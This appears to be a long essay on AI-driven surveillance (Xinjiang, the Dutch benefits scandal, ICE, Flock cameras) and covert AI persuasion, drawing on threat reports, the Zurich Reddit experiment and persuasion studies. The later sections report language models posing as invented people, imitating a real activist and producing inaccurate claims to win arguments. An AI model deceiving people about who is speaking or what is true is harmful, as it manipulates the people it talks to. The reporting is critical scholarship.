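The denial about ethnicity is hard to reconcile with the scoring. Kang found that administrators in Xinjiang often rated people out of 100 and took points off for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or just being Uyghur. On terrorism, OHCHR (2022), the UN office's assessment, concluded that many of the official signs of extremism may show nothing more than religious practice or personal opinion. Local authorities had circulated a list of 75 such signs, including suddenly giving up drinking and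 smoking. A bomber might do that, but so might thousands of people who have become more devout or taken a doctor's advice.

Officials have since also consulted the platform when vetting applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and when choosing Uyghurs to send to factories elsewhere in China. The company that built the platform also sold an IJOP system to Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region farther east with many Hui Muslims.

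### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities had a far better aim, which was to find parents who claimed too much childcare benefit. The state pays working parents up to 96% of their childcare costs, in advance. In 2013 the authorities began using a risk classification model to choose which claims to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, mainly from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

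Developers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. It gave each new application points on several dozen risk factors, and the more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher its score. The model also adjusted itself using new cases. Applicants with low scores got their money automatically. The highest-scoring applications went to a civil servant, who wasn't told why the model had picked them, and the office suspended those applicants' payments while it investigated.

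One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who weren't Dutch citizens got higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that looking at citizenship didn't amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That answer is weak, because a foreign parent scored higher than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical claim. The tax office had some reason to ask about status, since foreigners need legal residence to qualify, but it could have checked residence directly. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

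Officials also chose whom to investigate by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert that covered 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The alert had covered at most about one in forty of them.

Small mistakes could ruin families. Over a missing signature, a family could lose the whole benefit and have to repay even what it had already spent on childcare. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Debts could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The fraud hunt also had to be funded from the money it recovered, which rewarded officials for accusing people.

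The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to government answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Victims get at least €30,000 and have received €40,400 on average. Some of them came under suspicion through manual investigations rather than the model, and harsh rules caused much of the harm. Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal.

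Redress has been slow and has produced its own errors. About a third of the recognised victims, 14,805 parents, failed a first quick test and were recognised only after a full review. Judges have issued 17,937 orders for the compensation office to decide a case by a set date, and according to the Tweede Kamer document, the office missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

In both the Dutch scandal and Xinjiang, officials worked under pressure to produce results, acted on scores or flags that they could not properly question, and treated foreign ties as suspicious. But the Dutch state was looking for false claims, and its system harmed people largely because it was wrong about them or punished them far too harshly. A perfectly accurate Dutch model would have left honest parents alone, whereas a perfectly accurate Xinjiang platform would have put more people in the camps, because it would have found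 every Uyghur who prayed at home or had a sister abroad. The Dutch victims also had newspapers, judges and a parliament that could eventually force the government to admit what it had done, while the Aksu detainees had no right to a lawyer or a trial.

### The SyRI judgment and Amsterdam's fair model

A Dutch court had stopped another system before the cabinet fell. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let public bodies pool 17 categories of data, including taxes, debts, housing, education and benefits, to look for fraud. A data bureau replaced names with codes, ran the risk model, and restored the names of the people the model flagged. A ministry's inspectors then reviewed the flags and wrote risk reports. Cities had used SyRI on whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, and the law didn't require anyone to tell residents that the system had examined them.

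Civil-rights groups and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI. The state refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators, arguing that cheats would learn how to avoid them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and didn't forbid data linking. But they found that the law did not strike a fair balance between its purpose and the intrusion, because nobody outside could check how the system reached its results or whether it discriminated. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, which would have been very hard while the model was secret. The state did not appeal.

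Amsterdam then tried to build such a system responsibly. Its Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look, and to send fewer people for investigation than the city's caseworkers did. The city let journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* follow the project and inspect the model. The model used 15 features, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, sex, age and postcode. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can read, unlike the Dutch childcare model, which was secret.

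In tests on past cases, the first version of Amsterdam's model still wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens. Changing how much weight each past case carried in training nearly removed the gap. In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding those who needed investigation. The bias had also changed direction, with more Dutch citizens and more women now wrongly flagged. Amsterdam ended the experiment that November after spending about €500,000.

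Some of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose 20% of applications in one group and 10% in another contain serious errors. A model treats both groups alike, catching 60% of the bad applications and wrongly flagging 10% of the good ones. Then 60% of its flags are right in the first group, but only 40% in the second. Flagged people in the second group are more likely to be innocent, although the false alarm rates are equal. Adjusting the model to make its flags equally reliable in both groups would make the error rates unequal, unless the model made no mistakes or the groups had the same base rate. The city therefore has to choose which kind of fairness it wants. The base rates also usually come from past investigations, and may carry over the old bias.

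Amsterdam's failure shows that a fraud model that tests well on old cases may still fail on new applicants. It doesn't prove that a fair fraud model is impossible, since this was one model in one city over three months. The trial was the safeguard that worked, because the city compared the model with its own caseworkers and was willing to stop.

Denmark's welfare agency uses nationality in a model that looks for people who have moved abroad while drawing benefits. Fortune (2024) reported that Amnesty International found 90% of the cases opened because of this model were not fraud. The model could still do better than random checks, but for every fraud case it finds, about nine honest people also have to answer the agency's questions, and they are selected partly by nationality. In the Netherlands, a commission called in May 2026 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk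 of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

### Finding people to deport

The American company Palantir sells software that joins an organisation's separate databases, and ICE has used it to manage investigations since the 2010s. In April 2025 ICE gave the company about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to arrest, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and following each case through to deportation.

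In January 2026, 404 Media published details of another Palantir tool, ELITE. It gives officers a map of possible deportation targets, a file on each one, and a score for how likely the person is to live at the listed address. Some addresses come from the health department, which runs Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. An ICE officer testified in an Oregon case that his team had used the app to look for areas with many potential targets, and conceded that its addresses could be wrong.

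The score concerns an address, so a mistake may bring armed officers to a family that has nothing to do with the case. Using a correct address is also objectionable, because the patient gave it to get medical care. People who fear this use of their records, including parents whose children are citizens, may stop seeing doctors. A federal judge ruled in December 2025 that the health department could share basic details such as addresses with ICE, but not medical records. Palantir says its customers own the data and decide how to use it, and that its software logs what users do. Those logs could help an inspector trace misuse, but they don't stop an agency from using the system as its leaders intend.

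### Number-plate cameras and private grudges

A few officers have used police databases for personal purposes. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier of number-plate cameras, runs a network that thousands of police forces share. Its software reads the plates of passing cars and records their make, colour and bumper stickers. An officer can type in a plate and see where the car has been, often in other states and usually without a warrant.

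In early 2026, Wisconsin prosecutors charged police officers in Milwaukee and Menasha, in separate cases, with using Flock's cameras for personal reasons. The Milwaukee officer allegedly searched about 180 times in two months for the cars of someone he was dating and that person's former partner. One of the two found the searches on a website that collects police search logs. The Menasha officer allegedly tracked a former girlfriend. A Kansas police chief had earlier admitted to using Flock's cameras to follow his ex-girlfriend, with more than 200 searches over several months.

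Flock points out that it records every search and requires a reason. Those records are why such cases come to light. But an officer can type "investigation" as the reason, and the Milwaukee searches went on for weeks. A log deters misuse only if somebody reads it, and a police force that audits its own officers may not check carefully.

Searches that a department approves of pose the larger risk. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman, stating as the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Documents published later showed that his deputies had opened an investigation into the death of the fetus. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal, and the towns that had bought them to catch car thieves had no say in the search.

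### Language models as readers

The Xinjiang platform produced more alerts than its officials could honestly check. A language model could remove much of that limit because it can read messages and write reports all day.

OpenAI's threat reports contain early signs that security agencies are interested in using AI this way. In February 2025 the company said it had banned users, apparently in China, who had used ChatGPT to help debug and advertise a tool for monitoring social media. The users said the tool looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to Chinese authorities. OpenAI thought it ran on other companies' models. In October 2025 the company described a user, probably linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help planning a warning system for the movements of "high-risk" Uyghurs. The system would compare travel bookings with police records, much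 as the IJOP does. OpenAI had no evidence that anybody built it, so although these cases are good evidence of interest in such tools, they are weak evidence that anyone uses them.

Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence, was training a language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations, according to a March 2025 investigation by the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call. Officers would be able to ask it questions about the people under surveillance. The reporters relied on unnamed insiders, but also found a former officer describing the project in a public talk. They could not establish whether the unit had used the model. One source said that smaller AI models already helped the unit track human rights activists and Palestinian building work in the West Bank, as well as people planning attacks. Microsoft later withdrew some services from the unit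 over its mass storage of Palestinian phone calls.

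## What surveillance does wrong when it makes no mistakes

Robert Williams and most of the Dutch parents could complain that the system was wrong about them. Nikolay Glukhin couldn't, because the Moscow police detained the man they were looking for. The Uyghurs who really had taken calls from abroad couldn't either. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have given several explanations of what accurate surveillance does to people like them. These explanations differ on which systems are objectionable, so each needs to be tested on a real case.

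### Information taken out of its setting

Defining privacy as secrecy makes it hard to explain what Medicaid patients lose when ICE uses their addresses, because their neighbours and the postman already know where they live.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that surveillance violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from, even if the information is true and was gathered in public. Each setting, such as a clinic or a friendship, has norms about what is appropriate to reveal there and who may pass it on. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may describe a patient's symptoms to a colleague to help with a diagnosis, but may not give the patient's name.

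*Contextual Integrity* (2025), a set of course slides, divides a flow of information into five parts: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. In the Medicaid case, the same patient's address goes to a different recipient on different terms. The patient gave it to get care, and an immigration officer uses it to make an arrest.

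Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that an advantage in one sphere of life, such as wealth, shouldn't bring advantages in another, such as political office. She therefore calls public surveillance an injustice "and even tyranny". Her account also covers number-plate cameras. A passer-by may see a car outside a clinic, but doesn't know where it was last Tuesday or report to a sheriff in another state. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* criticizes her theory but accepts that it can explain why people keep a privacy interest in public places, and ranks it among the dominant theories of privacy in law and computer science.

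The slides define an acceptable flow, as a first approximation, as one that conforms to "entrenched" norms. This definition is weak because a government that has watched its citizens for thirty years could claim that watching them is the norm. In her later work, Nissenbaum also asks whether a practice serves the purposes of its setting and wider moral values. The Xinjiang platform fails that test, but the verdict now depends mostly on those values, and we still need an account of them.

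Raw data poses another difficulty, which Nissenbaum herself raised in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). Bare GPS coordinates appear to mean nothing, so norms about medical or family information don't cover them. A face embedding also appears to mean nothing until somebody compares it with another one.

### Readers and activists who hold back

Surveillance may also harm people whom it never flags. People who believe they are being watched may stop reading, saying or joining things that are lawful but might look bad. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. American judges have been wary of it, because it is hard to show what people would have done otherwise. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Army surveillance, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm. In 2013 it relied on that ruling to dismiss a challenge to surveillance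 by the National Security Agency.

Four months later, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, treated the disclosures as a natural experiment. He counted monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles whose subjects matched a US government list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views fell by about a fifth after June 2013, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

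A before-and-after comparison misleads if traffic was already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. He left out the article on Hamas, whose readership had risen sharply during two wars in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles dropped at once by just under 25%, and a monthly rise of about 41,000 views turned into a monthly fall of about 26,000. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views that June, so the drop for the articles on terrorism was roughly ten percentage points larger.

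Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles with articles on domestic security agencies. Views of the terrorism articles fell by about a quarter. Views of the security articles fell by 19% in one analysis, but by only 7% after he corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months, so the gap between the two groups depends on the method. Neither estimate for the security articles was statistically significant.

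Page views don't show who the readers were, where they lived, or whether they read the same things elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have drawn extra readers to articles on terrorism just before the disclosures, in which case part of the later fall was a return to normal. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid such topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the middle. Some readers probably did hold back, but the size and duration of the effect are uncertain.

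For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, journalists and human rights workers. All had experienced state surveillance or strongly suspected it, and many censored themselves. One Ugandan said that nervous television station owners had urged restraint, and that "now I have to talk in parables". An artist in Zimbabwe had turned down well-paid work for fear of clashing with the authorities. People also avoided anyone they thought the state was watching, and one Ugandan believed that even embassies did so.

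The damage to trust may matter most for politics. Activists suspected one another of informing. One in Zimbabwe had given up on big demonstrations, held small ones with trusted friends instead, and would leave friends at a bar without saying goodbye. The title of a companion study, *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023), comes from the same activist.

The researchers chose people already affected by surveillance, so the interviews can't show how common these reactions are. Much of the surveillance was carried out by informers and by men who followed people. Critics of the government in Zimbabwe also face torture and disappearance, and may fear the police far more than the surveillance itself. Murray and colleagues answer that milder versions of these reactions occur in democracies. They cite British landowners who let anti-fracking protesters camp on their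 land but withdrew their support after the police contacted them.

Most opponents of the NSA's programme for collecting data from American internet companies must object to more than its chilling effect. The programme began in 2007, but nobody avoided Wikipedia because of it until Snowden made it public. If the chilling effect were the only harm, Snowden would have caused it and the remedy would be better secrecy, a conclusion most opponents would reject.

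### At someone's mercy

Perhaps the objection to surveillance is to the power itself. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit revived an old idea of freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. A slave whose kind master never interferes can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and he has every reason to keep the master happy.

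By this argument, anyone who holds a searchable record of your movements, friends and opinions can interfere in your life when they choose. If nothing makes them answer for how they use it, you are at their mercy. That is already a loss of freedom, so the record makes you less free even before anyone uses it and even if you don't know it exists.

The Dutch judgment against SyRI fits this argument well. The judges reasoned from the right to private life, but they held it against the state that nobody outside could check its power. Flock's cameras fit too, because drivers have to rely on officers not to look up a former partner, even though most officers never do.

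One objection is that this argument would condemn any state strong enough to protect people, since such a state could also crush them. Pettit answers that power dominates people only when they can't control it. Warrants, independent inspectors and elections therefore reduce domination without abolishing the police. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue instead that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a very unlikely abuse hardly reduces it. That is a fair reply about a database that is well run today, but it is less reassuring about records that outlast the people who promised not to abuse them. ICE's store of face photographs, for example, will outlast three presidential terms.

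### Cheaper repression

A government that rules without its people's consent has to employ police, informers and soldiers to make them obey. If software picks out the likely troublemakers, enforcing obedience costs less and a bad government can last longer. That leaves everyone it governs worse off, including people no camera ever recognised.

It is hard to imagine a police force sending detectives to search the whole Moscow metro for Glukhin, a man with a cardboard figure, but with face recognition the search took very little work.

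One protester's case can't show whether surveillance makes a regime more stable. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with police purchases of face recognition, and found that police bought more in the quarter after unrest in their area. It was harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble.

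The economists therefore used the weather. Unrest depends partly on conditions such as rain and thunder, which the police don't control. If face recognition suppresses unrest, then weather that favours unrest should produce less of it where the police already own more of the technology. In simplified form, they estimated

*U* = *aW* + *bA* + *c*(*W* × *A*) + other factors

Here *U* is unrest, *W* is how much the weather favours unrest, and *A* is the police's past purchases, all measured in standard deviations (the typical distance of a value from the average). The estimates were about 0.92 for *a* and −0.23 for *c*. So in an area with average purchases, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where purchases were one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised it by about 0.69, a quarter less.

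Where the police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the software, the reduction was half or more. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so general modernisation is an unlikely explanation. Police forces also hired significantly fewer people a year after buying face recognition, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs. This is some of the best evidence that the software replaces people who watch.

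Nobody controlled the weather, but police forces chose what to buy, and those that bought more may have differed in other ways too. The unrest figures come from news reports and include demands and threats as well as protests. Beraja and colleagues also couldn't observe whether people stayed at home out of fear or the police detained them beforehand. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Firms that won police contracts after unrest also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments can buy technology that offers the same savings.

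Cheaper control isn't always bad, since a decent government could use the savings to prevent a pogrom. The argument from cost therefore depends on a judgment about the government, while the argument from domination applies to any operator nobody can hold to account.

### The case for watching

Many people answer these objections to surveillance by saying that they have nothing to hide. In *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2007) recalled that he and his colleagues had agreed that nobody had yet found a reply that would really register with the public. The best version of the argument accepts that innocent people want to keep some things private. It holds that only a few officials will see the information, or only computers will process it, that the officials have no interest in innocent people, and that such a small loss of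 privacy is worth bearing to stop an attack.

Solove answers that the "nothing to hide" argument treats privacy as the concealment of bad things and ignores what institutions do with information once they have it. He compares the problem to Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which a man can't find out what the court knows about him or what he is charged with. Ms. T, the woman on the Aksu list, had presumably not been hiding her sister's phone calls, but the government counted them against her. People can't know that they have nothing to hide unless they know what the government is looking for now and what it will look for later.

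Surveillance can do harm even if no person looks at the data. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, offered another defence of it in the *Washington Post* in 2005. He argued that a computer doesn't invade privacy because it isn't a sentient being, and that letting it sift the data first keeps most private messages from human eyes. Limiting what people can see does help. London's police, for example, say that their live cameras delete the face data of passers-by who trigger no alert, which is better than keeping it for officers to browse. But people who fear being watched will hold back before anyone looks, and whoever controls a stored record can look at it later. A machine that can itself stop a payment or send a warning can also do harm without a human reader.

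The strongest defence of surveillance is that it can protect rights. The girl London's cameras found with a convicted sex offender had a right to safety, and anyone who believes in Pettit's kind of freedom should care about that, because violent men dominate their victims. Human rights law therefore weighs what a measure achieves against the harm it does. Accurate surveillance can be justified, even though some people lose some privacy, if the search is narrow, the aim is good and someone independent checks the results.

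Murray and colleagues think courts often do this weighing badly. An agency can show judges an operation that succeeded, but nobody can document the meetings that surveillance kept from taking place. Judges also tend to trust the agency's claims because so much is secret. Legal surveillance can still be wrong. Iran's police are enforcing Iranian law when they search for uncovered women, but their aim is wrong.

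### Watching without watchers

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million people. Even so, it couldn't listen to everyone. Surveillance was expensive, which protected most people most of the time, even without a law to limit it. In a 2012 US Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Sonia Sotomayor similarly warned that cheap tracking evades the usual checks of "limited police resources and community hostility".

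Language models remove much of the remaining expense. Suppose a city's million adults each send 50 messages a day. A clerk who reads ten messages a minute for eight hours gets through 4,800, so reading all 50 million would take more than 10,000 clerks. Developers charge for language models by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. At 40 tokens a message and ten cents per million tokens, a model could read everything for about $200 a day. These figures are assumptions, and collecting the messages would cost extra, but the total would still be far less than 10,000 salaries.

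A government still needs people to make arrests, but it needs fewer if it knows exactly whom to arrest. Its employees also have fewer chances to act on their consciences. The Xinjiang official who faked checks to protect villagers could do so because the platform relied on officials to ask questions and type in the answers. A system that read the villagers' messages directly would rely much less on officials like him.

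## Covert persuasion, and what makes influence manipulative

A language model that can read a city's messages for a few hundred dollars a day can also reply to them. State propagandists, marketing firms, makers of companion apps and a group of university researchers have all used models to influence people who didn't know what was happening or hadn't agreed to it. Trying to change someone's mind is a normal part of politics and trade, so it isn't easy to say when it becomes wrong.

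### From a profile to a message

The operator of a persuasion campaign first collects the intended audience's posts, and a model sorts people by age, place, politics and worries. The model then writes messages for each group. The operator publishes these messages through personas, which are invented people with names, photographs and a history of harmless posts. Software counts the likes, views and replies, and the operator has the model write more messages like the ones that worked.

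*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a platform that carried out most of this cycle. An Istanbul technology company sold it for use in Malaysian politics. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to find tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. New accounts behaved like ordinary users before they joined the campaign. The customer could also set how many artificial views a politician received. The dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one senior official, but these came from the platform's own fake accounts and did not measure what Malaysians thought.

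An operator who can measure opinions directly can automate the last step of the cycle. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn the software wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect:

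*r*\* = arg max *V*(*h*, *r*ᵢ)

Here *h* is the conversation so far, the *r*ᵢ are the candidate replies, *V* is the predicted change in opinion, and *r*\* is the candidate with the largest *V*. The formula has no term for whether the reply is true.

Propagandists used to need a large staff to write fake news. According to Anthropic, one person in a district of Bangladesh did it with a program called "fake_news_3.py", which produced invented Bengali news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. The news was meant for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy.

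### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a token called a delta. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted comments there from dozens of accounts without telling anyone that a language model was writing them. According to The Decoder, they posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas.

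The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) cites warnings that malicious actors could use language models to manipulate public opinion. Most earlier evidence came from paid volunteers who knew they were in a study, whereas people on the forum were arguing about things they cared about. For some replies, a second model guessed personal characteristics such as age, sex and politics from the poster's earlier comments, so that the first model could tailor its argument. The researchers falsely told the second model that the users had given informed consent.

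The accounts also posed as invented people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to make sure it wasn't harmful, and evidently approved the ones written under these identities.

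The draft reported that the tailored replies succeeded 18% of the time, and PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* gives the main claim, that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments is a rate of about 8%, so the 18% must come from a narrower count. The posters had also come to the forum asking for counterarguments, a delta is easy to give, and nobody checked a month later whether the change of mind had lasted. The comparison with humans is unfair too, because the model could claim whatever life story suited the argument, while an honest commenter who has never been raped can't argue from that experience. Some of the model's success may have come from lies about who was speaking, and the study wasn't designed to measure how much.

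When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics commission had already investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. But it declined to block publication, writing that the study yielded important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". After a public outcry, the university told reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). It also said it would look into the matter in detail and review how it assesses such projects. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit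 users without consent* reports that Reddit was considering legal action and that its top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

The researchers could have asked the moderators for consent without spoiling the experiment, though asking each poster would have spoiled it. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without posting anything. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, thought the main damage was to the forum, which works only if people trust that they are talking to other people.

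### Influence operations and how far they reached

The Zurich researchers at least intended to tell people afterwards, but operators of covert influence campaigns don't. Most of what outsiders know about how these operators use AI comes from AI developers' threat reports. Investigators often grade such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale measures how far the material spread, so a high category doesn't mean anyone changed their mind.

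OpenAI and Anthropic gave these grades to campaigns they disrupted in 2026:

| Campaign | What the operator used the model for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Batches of 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous public comment | One |
| Some 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| The Malaysian platform | Targeting, fake accounts, false dossiers on an opposition politician | Two |
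| Staff of an exiled Iranian opposition group | Imitating a real activist in live chats | Two |
| Network linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencers, ghost-written testimony for the United Nations | Three |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, personas, lists of targets | Three |
| The Bangladeshi fake news | Headlines and stories for video | Three |
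| A Russian-run "expert community" | Social media posts promoting its website | Three (lower end) |
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Scripts and news items for a radio station | Four |

The highest grade was due to the radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, which already had listeners on 98.9 FM. The operator only needed the model to fill its airtime with pro-Russian and anti-French material that sounded local. Although the model made text easier to produce, Anthropic reports that most of the content it found elsewhere drew little or no genuine engagement.

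The International Burke Institute, a Russian "expert community", tried to make itself look authoritative. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copied from other publications. One was credited to an Australian professor of food science, who was presented as an expert on migration. The institute also published an index of national "sovereignty" that portrayed Russia favorably. ChatGPT wrote posts advertising the institute and its content. Few people saw them, though linked Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

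The record for 2025 is similar. Anthropic's March report described a firm for hire that ran more than 100 fake accounts and used Claude to decide when each should comment, like or share. Tens of thousands of real accounts responded, but nothing went viral. OpenAI's June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covers ten cases of various kinds, including influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, told NPR that using AI generally hadn't brought the operations more engagement.

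These reports probably understate what such campaigns can achieve. A developer can report only the operations it catches, sometimes before they have had time to grow, and it can't see those that run on another developer's model. A successful persona would also be hard to detect because it would look like an ordinary person with opinions. But Chinese police seem to have used ChatGPT for only a small part of their work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the model refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had it edit status reports on a much wider effort against critics at home and abroad, which OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

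A campaign that persuades nobody can still harm the people it uses. The operators linked to the exiled Iranian group gave Claude about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts so it could copy his style, then had it hold political conversations with his contacts, who seem not to have known that they were talking to Claude. The operators also kept profiles of people inside Iran, grouped by city, occupation and arrest history, and a leak could endanger those people.

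### The GoLaxy documents

In 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed leaked internal papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes the company's Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which harvests social media posts, builds a profile of each target and then engages the target through personas that adapt as they go. *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* (DiMolfetta) reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders.

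GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools aimed at individuals, and said it is not under any government's authority, according to Goldstein and Benson's essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control, though the papers indicate work with intelligence, party and military bodies. Such arrangements are common in China. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes private firms as a built-in part of the country's censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

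The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy collected and wanted to sell, but weaker evidence of its results, because a company seeking state contracts has reason to exaggerate. The researchers told Lawfare that GoLaxy's operations had targeted Hong Kong during the protests of 2020 and Taiwan before its 2024 election. The presidential candidate Beijing most opposed won that election, which suggests that the campaign's effect was limited but doesn't prove that it had none.

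### What one conversation can do

Experiments measure persuasion better than view counts do. The two best known appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group, and by almost 12 points with the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of these conversations remained.

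Tailoring the message, GoLaxy's main selling point, made little difference. Giving the model personal information about the participant increased agreement by less than half a point on average. Telling it to use facts and evidence had a much larger effect, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of agreement.

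Many of those claims were wrong. Over the whole study 81% were accurate, but when the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model and method. Ordering one model to make things up didn't make it more convincing, and David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The falsehoods were probably a by-product of having to produce a great many claims, because a model runs short of good ones.

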